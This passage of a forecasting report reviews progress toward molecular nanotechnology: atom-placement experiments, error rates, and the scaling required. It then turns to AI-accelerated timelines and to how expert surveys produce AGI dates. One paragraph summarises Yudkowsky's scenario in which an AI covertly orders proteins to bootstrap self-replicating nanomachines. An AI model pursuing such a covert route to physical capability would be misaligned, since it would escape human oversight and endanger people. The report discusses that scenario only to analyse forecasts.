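Cowie and colleagues repeated these steps to place nine carbon pairs (18 atoms) in the shape of an X, their largest pattern. They also added a second pair on top of one already in place to make a chain of four carbon atoms. They reported separate success rates for the four transfers needed to build two such chains (eight atoms) side by side.

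| Transfer | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair into a chain of four | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% |

In nine of the 24 failures, the tool pulled off a nearby hydrogen atom instead of leaving its carbon behind. The last transfer was the least reliable, partly because the new carbon sometimes formed an unintended structure, possibly by bonding with the finished chain next to it. Such crowding could become a bigger problem in dense solids, where every new atom has close neighbours.

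### Removing silicon, and what the results imply

In the companion paper *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) show how much the design of the tool matters. On bare silicon, the germanium tool left its carbon pair behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The researchers then made a version with shorter legs and replaced the germanium with carbon, which holds the pair more tightly. The new version removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 K and all 100 at 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. They used it to cut an L-shaped pattern by removing about ten atoms.

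These results answer part of Smalley's objection. The reactions took place in a vacuum, with no enzyme or liquid, and the only motion during each reaction was straight towards the surface and back. The results also support Drexler's reply that a designer can change the conditions when a reaction goes wrong. Preparing the site raised the success rate for adding carbon from 54% to 93%, and changing the tool made silicon removal reliable.

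But the list of reliable reactions is still very short. CBN has shown that it can remove hydrogen, remove silicon, and add carbon pairs to silicon or to other carbon pairs. Its structures are at most a few atoms high, so it has barely begun building in three dimensions, and it has not made a moving part.

Theory is only of limited help in adding reactions to the list. In Cowie and colleagues' calculations on small model molecules, the carbon–germanium bond was slightly stronger than the carbon–silicon bond. That would favour the carbon staying on the tool, yet in the experiments it usually moved to the silicon. A more detailed simulation gave the right result, but if predictions depend on differences this small, chemists will have to test each new reaction in the laboratory.

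Outsiders also have to take much of this on trust. Everyone who wrote the companion paper works or has worked for CBN, which has filed patents on the method and treats the underlying data as its intellectual property. The researchers identify each product indirectly, by comparing its image with simulations and tracking changes in the tool. *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene* (2026) gives them some further support, since it describes making the same carbon pair on silicon by a different method, but it also comes from CBN. If another laboratory repeated the transfers, that would be stronger evidence.

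### From eight atoms to a useful product

Multiplying the four success rates gives about 70%, the chance of building the eight-carbon structure without a mistake. That is impressive for single-molecule chemistry, but the chance falls quickly with more steps. If each step succeeds with probability p and nobody corrects errors, a build of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Steps | Chance of a perfect build at 93% per step | At 99.9% per step | Failure rate per step that gives an even chance |
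|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | 99% | 1 in 15 |
| 100 | 0.07% | 90% | 1 in 145 |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 37% | 1 in 1,400 |
| 1,000,000 | Practically zero | Practically zero | 1 in 1.4 million |

If each step succeeds 93% of the time, a 100-step build without error correction would succeed less than once in a thousand tries. The perfect record for silicon removal, 163 successes in a row, doesn't establish that much longer builds would work either. A tool that failed 1.8% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of matching that record, but would complete a 100-step build only about one time in six.

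Correcting errors changes these odds more than any likely improvement in a single reaction. If an operator could find and repair nine out of ten mistakes, the effective failure rate would fall from 7% to 0.7%, and a 100-step build would succeed about half the time. CBN can already find many mistakes because it takes an image after each attempt, but repair is much less advanced. In their one example, which they call "preliminary", Blue and colleagues used another tool to remove an extra silicon atom that had come loose and stayed on the surface.

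Another approach is to build small parts, test them and throw away the bad ones. The National Research Council noted that ordinary manufacturing does this by sorting and purifying components before assembly. Suppose a 100-step product consists of ten parts that take ten steps each. If each step succeeds 93% of the time, a factory would have to start about 21 parts to get ten good ones, using roughly 210 steps. Building the whole product before testing it would take about 140,000 steps for each success. The saving would be smaller in practice because joining the parts can also fail. CBN has also not yet shown that it can detach a finished part and attach it to another.

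A factory would need many devices working at once, as well as reliability, because atoms are so small. A gram of carbon holds 5 × 10²² atoms. One device placing a million atoms a second, the speed Drexler expected, would take about 1.6 billion years to assemble a gram. Moving two atoms at a time, as CBN does, would only halve that. At a million atoms a second each, about 580 billion devices would be needed to make a gram in a day.

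Chipmaking methods might supply some of this parallelism. Barrera and colleagues etched an array of small silicon probes about four millionths of a metre apart to test how well the probes could be cleaned. At that spacing, 580 billion probes would cover about nine square metres, or around 130 standard silicon wafers. The main difficulties would be positioning every probe accurately, keeping it supplied with fresh tools, checking its work and running it at a speed that no such instrument has approached.

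Devices that could copy themselves would reach such numbers much faster. Starting from one device, the total would pass 580 billion after 40 doublings. If each device contained a billion atoms and could place a million a second, it would copy itself in about 17 minutes, and all the doublings would take about 11 hours. The difficulty is building the first device. It would need an error rate of around one in a billion, or a design that still worked with some atoms out of place. Drexler proposed including spare parts that take over when others fail, which would allow more errors but make the device larger.

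Error correction and either massive parallelism or self-copying are therefore the milestones that matter most for a forecast. A larger carbon pattern, or a rise from 93% to 97%, would be progress, but most of the work needed for manufacturing would remain. Some products could arrive much sooner because they need very few atoms in exact positions. Cowie and colleagues mention molecular electronics and silicon quantum devices. These might make CBN's method profitable, but they would not provide the general-purpose factory that Drexler described.

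### Designed proteins and DNA

The protein route Drexler proposed in 1981 starts with machinery that evolution has made reliable. A bacterial ribosome, which builds proteins, consists of about 55 different proteins and several strands of RNA, and these parts can assemble themselves in a test tube. By 2006 researchers had altered a natural protein motor so that adding zinc stopped it and removing zinc started it again.

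Designing proteins has since become far easier. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new ones by computer, and Ventura lists AI-designed proteins among the main advances towards Drexler's goal, but still describes the molecular factory as a long-term goal. Drexler wanted to use proteins to build machines that could position other molecules on command, and eventually to make materials stiffer than protein. New proteins are only components for such machines, so success in designing them is weak evidence of how soon anyone will build the machines.

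DNA is easier to design with because its strands pair up according to simple rules. In a technique called DNA origami, chemists choose sequences that make a long strand fold into a planned shape. Researchers have made boxes, gears and rotors this way, according to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024). While CBN builds one structure at a time, a small batch of DNA origami yields about 10¹² copies at once, more than the number of devices needed to make a gram of carbon in a day.

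DNA does not allow fine control. A typical flat origami has about 200 separately addressable points in an area of 8,000 to 10,000 square nanometres, so neighbouring points are six or seven nanometres, or tens of atoms, apart. CBN, by contrast, involves choosing individual bonds. DNA structures are also soft, and chemists are still working on their stability, size and cost of production.

These routes could complement each other. In the 2003 letters, Drexler suggested using self-assembly to make simple molecular machines in liquid, then using those machines to build systems with more control. This would avoid making billions of microscope probes, but it requires moving from soft, self-assembled parts to mechanically guided chemistry. Until someone demonstrates that step, progress with DNA or proteins is only indirect evidence about Drexler's factory.

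### AI-guided placement at Oak Ridge

*Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that uses AI to do much of a microscope operator's work. One program finds carbon monoxide molecules on a copper surface and assigns each to a target position. Another, trained by reinforcement learning on earlier attempts, chooses the voltage, current and speed for dragging each molecule there with the microscope's tip. The system arranged 37 molecules into a lattice, and measurements confirmed that electrons in the copper behaved much as they do in graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms.

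This is a simpler task than CBN's. The molecules slide across a flat metal surface and don't bond to one another, so they form a pattern rather than a solid part. In an earlier test, the system counted a placement as successful if the molecule landed within 0.3 nanometres of its target, which is about one atomic spacing in the copper. That is accurate enough for some electronic patterns, but in mechanosynthesis an error of that size could cause a bond to the wrong atom.

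The automation is still relevant because CBN's procedure is also a long cycle of imaging, aligning, approaching and checking. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) opens by describing more than 25 hours of work without a human operator, but later reports that a person must still sometimes repair the tip, as happened while the system was building the lattice.

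Building the lattice took about 900 moves over 25 hours, or roughly 24 moves per molecule. AI can therefore spare researchers much of the tedium, but the microscope remains slow. The system placed one molecule about every 40 minutes, while Drexler expected a single device to work more than two billion times faster.

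## Getting a date for molecular nanotechnology

In CBN's experiments, researchers put a few chosen atoms where they wanted them. Those experiments don't show when anyone will build a factory that works this way. Forecasters have offered dates for such a factory since 1986, mostly with even less evidence.

### Forty years of dates

According to Peter McCluskey in *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, Drexler predicted in *Engines of Creation* that molecular assemblers would arrive in about 30 years, or around 2016. Moravec reviewed the book at the time, took its estimate to be under fifty years, and agreed with it. Drexler disliked being asked for a date. At a Senate hearing in 1992, he told Al Gore that he could calculate how molecular machinery would behave but not how fast a research programme would progress. He then said that fifteen years "would not be surprising" for major applications.

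Two years later, in advice the Foresight Institute quoted in a 2018 article, he said that someone counting on the benefits should cautiously plan on 20 years, and someone worried that a competitor would get there first should plan on 10. These figures include safety margins in opposite directions, so neither is a best guess. The same article gives Kurzweil's 2005 forecast, which put advanced nanotechnology in 2025 and its widespread use in manufacturing in the late 2020s. It also cites James Burke, a British historian of science, who wrote in 2013 that everyone would own a "nano-fabricator" by 2042.

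Two other forecasts were more methodical. A 1993 prediction in *Wired*, archived by Elon University, extended the trend in miniaturisation until devices reached molecular size, around 2015. In the early 2000s Merkle and Robert Freitas started the Nanofactory Collaboration, which planned its work in stages. It expected to demonstrate mechanosynthesis, use it to assemble complex structures and run the process in parallel by 2023, then have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

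| Forecast | What was to exist | Date | What existed then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 1986 | Molecular assemblers | About 2016 | Molecular motors made by ordinary chemistry |
| Drexler, 1992 | Major, large-scale applications | About 2007 | Microscopes that could move single atoms |
| *Wired*, 1993 | Electronic devices of molecular size | About 2015 | Chips with transistors tens of nanometres across |
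| Drexler, 1994 | Nanotechnology, for planning purposes | 2004 to 2014 | No assembler |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Advanced nanotechnology | 2025 | CBN's first single-molecule reactions |
| Nanofactory Collaboration | Parallel molecular assembly | 2023 | No parallel assembly |
| Nanofactory Collaboration | Commercial nanofactories | 2030 | Still open |
| Burke, 2013 | A nano-fabricator for everyone | 2042 | Still open |

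Others declined to give a date. Nelson and Shipbaugh (1995), in *The Potential of Nanotechnology for Molecular Manufacturing*, a study for RAND, thought the field too immature for a detailed road map to be fully credible. In *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, Pescovitz asked Smalley in 1997 how long it would take, and Smalley answered that there was "no sensible way of telling right now". Even Drexler and his co-authors, in the Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, called the timetable unpredictable, because it would depend on how much effort people chose to make.

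In 2007 Foresight, the research organisation Battelle and the Waitt Family Foundation published *Technology Roadmap for Productive Nanosystems*, a study of the route from existing nanotechnology to atomically precise manufacturing. In 2018 James Lewis of Foresight saw no sign that anyone was close to a general-purpose device, and suggested re-examining the possible paths and timelines. He also wondered whether the technology would always appear to be about 20 years away. Zyvex Labs, a company that works on atomic-scale fabrication, called nanotechnology "almost certain" within twenty years in an undated paper, so it is unclear when that period ends.

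### Why the field stalled

Drexler and his critics explain the slow progress differently. In 2015 Drexler told Open Philanthropy, which was reviewing the field, that researchers were stuck because they could not agree on whether the technology was feasible or how to develop it. Richard Jones, a physicist then at the University of Sheffield, thought progress was slow mainly because the science is hard, though he accepted that ambitious and uncertain projects struggle to get funding.

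The word "nanotechnology" also changed its meaning. Drexler told Open Philanthropy (2015) that it now often refers to largely unrelated work on materials and small devices. Funding went mainly to this newer kind of work. The US government budgeted more than $1.5 billion for its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2015 but had no focused programme for atomically precise manufacturing. By comparison, Foresight's revenue in 2013 was about $814,000. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 book by Freitas and Merkle, Zyvex was the only company that had explicitly made molecular assemblers a long-term goal.

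The writer Adam Keiper argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that this shift in government funding had sidetracked molecular nanotechnology, and Drexler backed him. IEEE Spectrum's *Is a Lack of Government Funding Holding Back Molecular Nanotechnology* accepts that politics may have played a part but doubts that a shortage of money explains why there were so few experiments.

McCluskey thinks private investors had good reasons not to fund molecular nanotechnology. The research might take 10 to 20 years on a typical budget, and whoever finished first would struggle to keep the profits, because customers could use the first assemblers to build better ones. He compares this to early operating systems, which gave IBM and Bell Labs little advantage over Microsoft and Apple. He suspects that the work needed a government capable of something like the Manhattan Project, and that the United States lost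 that ability around 1970.

The one laboratory that joined the Nanofactory Collaboration provides some evidence on the technical side. Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham began attempting mechanosynthesis on diamond in 2008. After ten months it had only a few blurred images of the surface. A microscope tip that touches silicon can be restored on the spot, but one damaged on diamond has to be moved to a metal sample for repair and then back. The group switched to silicon, where it managed to flip pairs of surface atoms back and forth. By then the collaboration had published about a dozen theoretical papers on building with diamond, which nobody could test.

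CBN is a partial test of the funding explanation. Jones estimated in 2015 that $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field. CBN's project was planned to cost $220 million over five years, about three times as much per year. The money produced results that no one had achieved before, so Drexler and Keiper were right that some experiments only lacked funding. But the largest pattern so far contains 18 atoms. The difficulty of the chemistry now looks like the bigger obstacle, and more funding in the 1990s would probably not have made the early forecasts come true.

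Slow progress doesn't show that the idea is wrong. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* concedes that experimenters have achieved little since Drexler's 1992 book, but notes that theorists laid some of the foundations of computing and rocketry decades before anyone built a working version. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* also makes a comparison with computing, where inventors had electrical relays long before they had a good theory of computation. Molecular manufacturing is in the opposite position, with a theory but not the tools to carry it out. These comparisons are encouraging mainly because they leave out ideas that had a theory but never worked.

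### Why there is no trend to extrapolate

Compute forecasts are based on decades of measurements in one unit, but no such record exists for molecular nanotechnology. Counting the atoms placed in each experiment would be a misleading measure of progress. In 1989 researchers at IBM slid 35 xenon atoms across a metal surface to spell the company's name, and in 2026 CBN reported bonding 18 carbon atoms to silicon. The second achievement is much more relevant to manufacturing, although it involved fewer atoms.

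The 1993 forecast in *Wired* extrapolated a real trend in chipmaking, but chipmaking doesn't involve choosing which atoms bond. That trend lasted because customers paid for each generation of chips, which financed the next. The first steps towards an assembler have few buyers, so sales haven't financed steady progress in the same way. CBN's budget comes to about $44 million a year, while AI companies and their suppliers invest more than 20,000 times as much.

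A useful series would track the largest structure that a laboratory can build to an exact design, counting only atoms whose bonds the designers chose. A self-copying device might need about a billion atoms. Going from 18 atoms to a billion takes about 26 doublings. The record would reach a billion around 2052 if it doubled every year, or around 2104 if it doubled every three years. Nobody can say which date is closer, because there are not yet two comparable measurements taken several years apart.

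Yield and speed would need separate data series. CBN's best-known transfer fails about 7% of the time, and that rate would have to halve 16 times to reach one in a million. The automated microscope at Oak Ridge would have to double its speed about 31 times to match the million operations a second that Drexler expected from each device. Progress on one measure could hide a lack of progress on another, since a laboratory can usually improve its yield by working more slowly. The number of different reactions that work reliably might matter as much as any of these, and nobody tracks it either.

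Even good data series would leave out steps that no one has attempted. In the comments on *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, a physicist who did a doctorate with scanning tunnelling microscopes argues that using them to print structures of more than about 200 atoms is a dead end. The physicist says that atoms stick to the tool in unpredictable clusters, and that a molecular ratchet meant to feed them in one at a time will sometimes run backwards. Another commenter replies that this is an ordinary engineering problem, because a ratchet driven with more energy reverses less often.

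The reply is right about the ratchet. The chance of a reversal falls exponentially with the energy spent on each step. At 20 times the typical thermal energy, it is about e⁻²⁰, or one in 500 million. A device doing a million steps a second would slip about once every eight minutes. Doubling the energy would stretch that to thousands of years, but the device would release more heat. The physicist's other worry has no such simple remedy. A stray gas molecule that settles on the machinery can shift the atom being held by a hundredth of a nanometre, enough to make that atom occasionally bond in the wrong place.

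The two also disagree about what the failures mean. The commenter compares someone struggling with today's microscopes to an early blacksmith who concludes, after a few lumpy attempts, that iron can never be made into gears. The physicist answers that a builder may believe for a long time that an idea needs only better engineering, when the design itself is at fault. Until someone gets past the obstacle, the evidence looks much the same in both cases. A forecaster therefore has to allow for some steps taking a year, some taking fifty, and some being impossible.

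### Present estimates

Open Philanthropy's 2015 review is still one of the few attempts to collect dates from people who know the field. It drew on conversations with five of them. Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, thought that manufacturing powerful enough to change society significantly might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. Moriarty, Jones and the neurotechnology researcher Adam Marblestone all expected it to take longer.

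The decade has passed, but the forecast remains untested because neither condition was met. In 2022 Drexler described the field as still "in the process of building tools that will enable us to build tools", according to Contrary Research's *The Prospects of Molecular Manufacturing*. Hanson guessed in 2013 that something equivalent to advanced nanotechnology was one to three centuries away. These estimates have little in common, but they all imply that the work has many stages left.

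A median date for molecular nanotechnology has to account for the chance that it isn't possible at all. A forecaster who thinks it has a 40% chance of being feasible has no median date, since the probability that it arrives by any given year can never reach 50%. The same forecaster might say "2110, if it can be done", and a reader who ignores the condition will take the forecast to be much more optimistic than it is.

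The most confident recent statement comes from China and concerns atomic-scale manufacturing, a broader technology than molecular nanotechnology. Gao (2026), in *专家共议原子级制造 10年内或将迎来产业发展新浪潮*, reports that Song Fengqi, a physicist at Nanjing University, said at a public discussion in August that atomic-scale manufacturing might see a wave of industrial development within ten years. Song's examples include single-layer materials for sensors and lasers, beams of atomic clusters that machine chips without damaging them, and a facility that makes over a thousand new kinds of molecule in five minutes.

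Industry could adopt all of these without anyone building a molecular assembler, so Song's forecast could come true in full without bringing Drexler's factory any closer. The forecast does suggest that laboratories working at this scale will get more money and better instruments, which might also help researchers build an assembler.

### When the date depends on AI

If AI automates scientific research, it could take over the work on nanotechnology as well. The date then becomes

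date = the earlier of (human path) and (automated science + lag)

where the lag is the time AI needs to get from its first day as an automated scientist to a working factory. The starting point is later than the dates for a superhuman AI researcher, who only has to be good at AI research. Designing molecular machines takes chemistry, physics and a feel for temperamental instruments.

One of the main disagreements about AI, Cotra writes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, is how long physical technology will lag behind it. She asks readers to suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as materials, batteries and robotics, and to estimate how many years of progress at the old pace each calendar year would bring. On the fast view, AI first improves itself for some months while physical technology hardly changes. It then needs only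 months, weeks or days to create things that would have taken people centuries, such as molecular nanotechnology. On the slow view, AI must also automate factories and laboratories, so the same change takes years. Many skeptics expect research to go only modestly faster.

A century of progress in a month is a 1,200-fold speedup. Computers can plausibly speed up calculation and design that much, but people have argued at length about whether they can do the same for chemistry. The argument started from a scenario Yudkowsky described in 2022, in which an AI orders designed proteins from a laboratory, uses them to build more capable machinery, and eventually produces "diamondoid bacteria", microscopic machines that copy themselves using sunlight and common elements from the air. Yudkowsky coined the phrase, which is not a term from chemistry, and people who work on nanoscale simulation and mechanosynthesis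 objected to it.

#### Why the lag might be short

AI could take a different route from the one people have tried. Diamond is appealing because it is stiff, but there are an enormous number of other possible materials, and AI could look for the one that is easiest to build with. Several people who defended Yudkowsky's conclusion abandoned diamond for this reason. AI could also use only reactions it can predict well, much as engineers prefer parts whose behaviour they understand.

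A developer with enough chips could run a very large number of copies of an advanced AI, and together they might do more research on molecular nanotechnology than people ever have. They would read about every relevant experiment, including the failures. Machine-learning models already estimate the forces between atoms much faster than older methods, and at least one trained only on crystals has also worked on liquids and gases.

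Experiments could also go faster. The experts at the Chinese discussion agreed that AI and automation should speed up the cycle of trial, error and improvement, and Oak Ridge has shown that software can run a microscope for a day at a time. Where robots aren't available, people could do the physical work for the AI. An open effort with government support would not face the delays that secrecy adds to Yudkowsky's scenario, so arguments that an AI could not develop nanotechnology unnoticed have little bearing on the date.

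#### Why it might be long

The equations that govern electrons are too hard to solve exactly for more than a few atoms, so chemists approximate. In the standard method, density functional theory, the computation grows roughly as the cube of the number of atoms. A thousand times more compute therefore handles a system only ten times larger. The method's common forms also poorly model the weak attraction between neighbouring surfaces, which strongly affects nanoscale moving parts.

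Simulations that use different approximations can contradict each other. Freitas, Merkle and their colleagues simulated a germanium tool placing a pair of carbon atoms on diamond, and the tool failed to deposit the pair four times out of five. In a later, more detailed simulation, it succeeded every time. The Nottingham group could not settle the matter because it never got a clear enough view of the surface. Roughly two decades after the first simulations, CBN carried out a similar reaction on silicon and found that its own simpler calculations gave the wrong result.

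More intelligence helps less when data are scarce. AI learned to predict how proteins fold by training on a huge public collection of measured structures. No such collection exists for mechanosynthesis, and some of the published chemistry that might substitute for it contains errors that are found only when someone repeats the work. A model trained on the existing data may be very accurate on familiar reactions but wrong about new ones, and researchers would have to run experiments to find out which predictions are wrong.

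Very few laboratories are equipped for this work. A new team would need microscopes that work in ultra-high vacuum near absolute zero, and would have to synthesise tool molecules and learn how they behave on a surface, which could take years. Robots might do this faster, but someone would have to build them first. Moriarty, asked about Yudkowsky's scenario in 2023, pointed out that nobody had used a scanning probe to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure in the 33 years since the first single-atom experiments.

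The strongest objections apply to an AI that must get everything right by thought alone. Few people who expect a short lag need that assumption, since an AI with years and a national research budget could collect the missing data itself. The lag then depends on how many rounds of experiment the AI must run one after another, and how long each round takes. Running many tests at once saves time only if none depends on the results of another.

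### A short lag and a long one

Suppose that AI thinks so fast that its planning takes no time. In an optimistic case, equipping the laboratories takes one year, 40 successive rounds of experiments at two weeks each take about a year and a half, and going from the first working device to useful factories takes another year. The total lag is then about 3.5 years. In a pessimistic case, equipping the laboratories takes three years, 80 rounds at two months each take 13.3 years, and getting to useful factories takes four years, for a total of about 20 years.

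| Automated science arrives | Short lag | Long lag |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2028 | Early 2032 | Late 2048 |
| Mid-2045 | Early 2049 | Late 2065 |

An early AI with a long lag and a late AI with a short lag give almost the same date for molecular nanotechnology. A human path that took until 2110 would be slower than the AI path in all four cases. Burke's date of 2042 would be earlier than the AI path's date in three of them, which shows how optimistic it was.

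A smarter AI would shorten this estimate by needing fewer rounds. Halving the number of rounds in the pessimistic case saves almost seven years, while cutting each round from two months to two weeks saves about ten. Cotra's fast view requires a much larger speedup than either. If the whole job takes six months and each round takes two weeks, there is time for at most 13 rounds, even if the equipment is already in place. Finishing in so few rounds seems unlikely for a technology whose first reliable reactions took a well-funded company years to develop, unless AI finds a much easier route.

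The people Open Philanthropy interviewed thought that an observer who followed the field closely would be very unlikely to miss the approach of dangerous capabilities, unless a government developed them in secret. They were judging research done at a human pace. A lag of 3.5 years would give at most 3.5 years of warning, and in the first year an observer might see little except orders for vacuum equipment.

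The probability of molecular nanotechnology also depends on the forecast for AI. Suppose a forecaster gives molecular nanotechnology a 50% chance of being feasible, and a 40% chance of following by 2040 if it is feasible and transformative AI has arrived by 2036. Cotra's 2020 forecast gave less than a 20% chance of such AI by 2036, which makes the chance of nanotechnology by this route less than 4%. Her 2022 revision to 35% raises it to 7%, and an estimate of 80% would raise it to 16%, with no new information about chemistry. The human path might add a percentage point or two. A forecaster who is certain that the AI will arrive by 2036 would still get only 20% by this route. To go higher, they would have to become more confident that the factory can be built, or that AI can build it quickly.

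## Reading expert surveys

Most of the dates so far come from small groups of forecasters with their own models. In a survey, many more experts estimate when a milestone will be reached, and each decides how to weigh compute, benchmarks and adoption. Other writers usually quote the result as a single year, most often 2047. That year depends heavily on how the surveyors worded the question and combined the answers.

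### How answers become a year

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes how AI Impacts ran its 2023 survey. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the chance that AI would reach the milestone within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years.

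Asking for the year an event will reach a fixed probability produces a different date from asking for its probability by a fixed year, though the two should agree. For high-level machine intelligence (machines that beat people at every task), fixed probabilities alone put the 50% point at 2040, 17 years away, while fixed years alone put it at 2057, 34 years away. AI Impacts weights the two forms equally because it doesn't know which is more accurate. The gap may arise because asking when something will be 90% likely implies that it is coming, whereas someone asked about the next 20 years can answer 0%.

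The analysts then fit a gamma curve to each person's three answers. This curve starts at zero on the day of the survey and climbs towards 100%, and two adjustable numbers set its shape. Among people who were given fixed probabilities and asked when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. A gamma curve through the 50% point can pass close to the other two, reaching 10% at 4.9 years and 90% at 53 years. But because every gamma curve climbs towards 100%, the method cannot represent someone who thinks the milestone may never come.

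The gamma curves fit some people's answers badly. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the example of a respondent who put the chance within 150 years at 90%, while the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with ones that pass exactly through all three of each person's answers, the combined result hardly changed.

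How analysts combine the curves matters more. AI Impacts averages the probabilities for each year. Suppose five respondents put the chance of a milestone by some early year at 1%, 5%, 20%, 60% and 95%. The average is 36%, but the median is 20%. If they put the chance by a much later year at 30%, 70%, 90%, 99% and 100%, the average is 78% and the median is 90%. Averaging gives a more spread-out forecast than taking the median, because a few confident people raise the average in the early years and a few doubters lower it in the late ones.

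Averaging the forecast years doesn't work. When AI Impacts asked how many years it would be until there was a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation, the median answer was 70 years, but a few enormous answers pulled the mean up to about 784,000 years.

Adamczewski prefers to use medians and to pool the question about tasks with the similar question about occupations. The table compares this analysis with the original method.

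| Question and method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, average of curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, average of curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions pooled, median of curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The occupations figure of 2110 comes from Adamczewski's recalculation; the published figure is 2116. Most of the shift from 2047 to 2073 comes from pooling the questions, while taking medians narrows the range. Adamczewski has very low confidence that medians are an improvement, so the table is better evidence of how much the method affects the dates than of which date is right.

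### The AI Impacts series

AI Impacts has run its survey four times. In 2016 and 2022 it invited people who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR, and the number of respondents rose from 738 to 2,778. Respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey.

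The date therefore moved by one year in the six years between the first two surveys, and by thirteen years in the one year between the last two. The surveyors asked almost identical questions each time, and the additional venues had no notable effect on opinion, so the researchers seem to have changed their minds. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the last two surveys.

But their forecasts of when AI would be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, barely changed. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both years, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Part of the difference arises because a task expected within eight years cannot move thirteen years earlier. The larger shift may also reflect a general impression that AI was progressing faster, which respondents did not work through task by task.

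The 2023 result looks less dramatic when compared with an earlier poll of experts, which Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* and first published in short form in 2014. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The polls asked different people, so small differences mean little. Still, the typical date seems to have changed little over about a decade of rapid progress in machine learning.

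AI Impacts carried out its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the survey had more than 1,000 respondents, and that their median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematics problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

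In the 2023 survey, the forecast for solving the same kind of problem was 27 years away, in about 2050. Unless the two figures combine answers differently, researchers moved this date later in a year when AI was getting better at mathematics. The delay in publication is also a problem, because a survey that takes over a year and a half to appear describes what researchers thought several generations of models ago.

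### Why tasks and occupations give different dates

The 2023 survey's most puzzling result is the 69-year gap between its forecast dates for machines being able to do every task (2047) and every occupation (2116). An occupation is a collection of tasks, or perhaps one complicated task, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every occupation, or be very close to it.

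The gap also exceeded sixty years in 2016 and 2022, so it isn't a fluke of one survey. Nor can it come from asking different kinds of people, because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random. In 2023, 1,714 people answered about tasks and 774 about occupations.

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap of decades between the answers about tasks and occupations, but they suggest several possible causes. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This could explain such a large gap only if many researchers thought a major disruption likely, which seems implausible. Respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" and of mental work when they read "tasks".

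The order of the questions is a more convincing explanation. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job that would be among the last. Thinking about a particular job brings its difficulties to mind. The largest group of answers, 91, named jobs in computing and mathematics, followed by 77 in the sciences. Many researchers evidently expected work like their own to be automated last, although software has since become one of the first fields where AI does much of the work.

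Respondents may also have estimated when AI would be adopted, even though the question told them not to. Specialists have made this mistake even with the question's wording available to them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the occupations estimate as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". A researcher hurrying through a survey could easily misread the question the same way.

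The individual answers support the idea that people understood the question differently. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents who thought full automation almost impossible by then and another who thought it almost certain. If everyone had the same event in mind and was only unsure when it would happen, more of them would probably have given answers in between.

If many respondents were predicting when automation would be adopted, 2116 would be some evidence for the economic skeptics. But nobody knows how many were, so the 69-year gap between the two dates can't serve as an estimate of the delay between capability and use. Ignoring the later date isn't justified either, though most writers seem to do so. Adamczewski checked 20 papers that cite the survey and found that seven gave at least one of the dates. Six of those gave only the date for tasks, and none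 gave only the date for occupations.

### A panel that answers every month

AI Impacts surveys whoever replies in a given year. The Forecasting Research Institute instead asks a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, new questions each month. The panel began in 2025 with about 340 experts, including computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers. It also includes about 60 superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, and a sample of the American public.

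The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April 20 to May 11, 2026. It defines AGI as a system on the market that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

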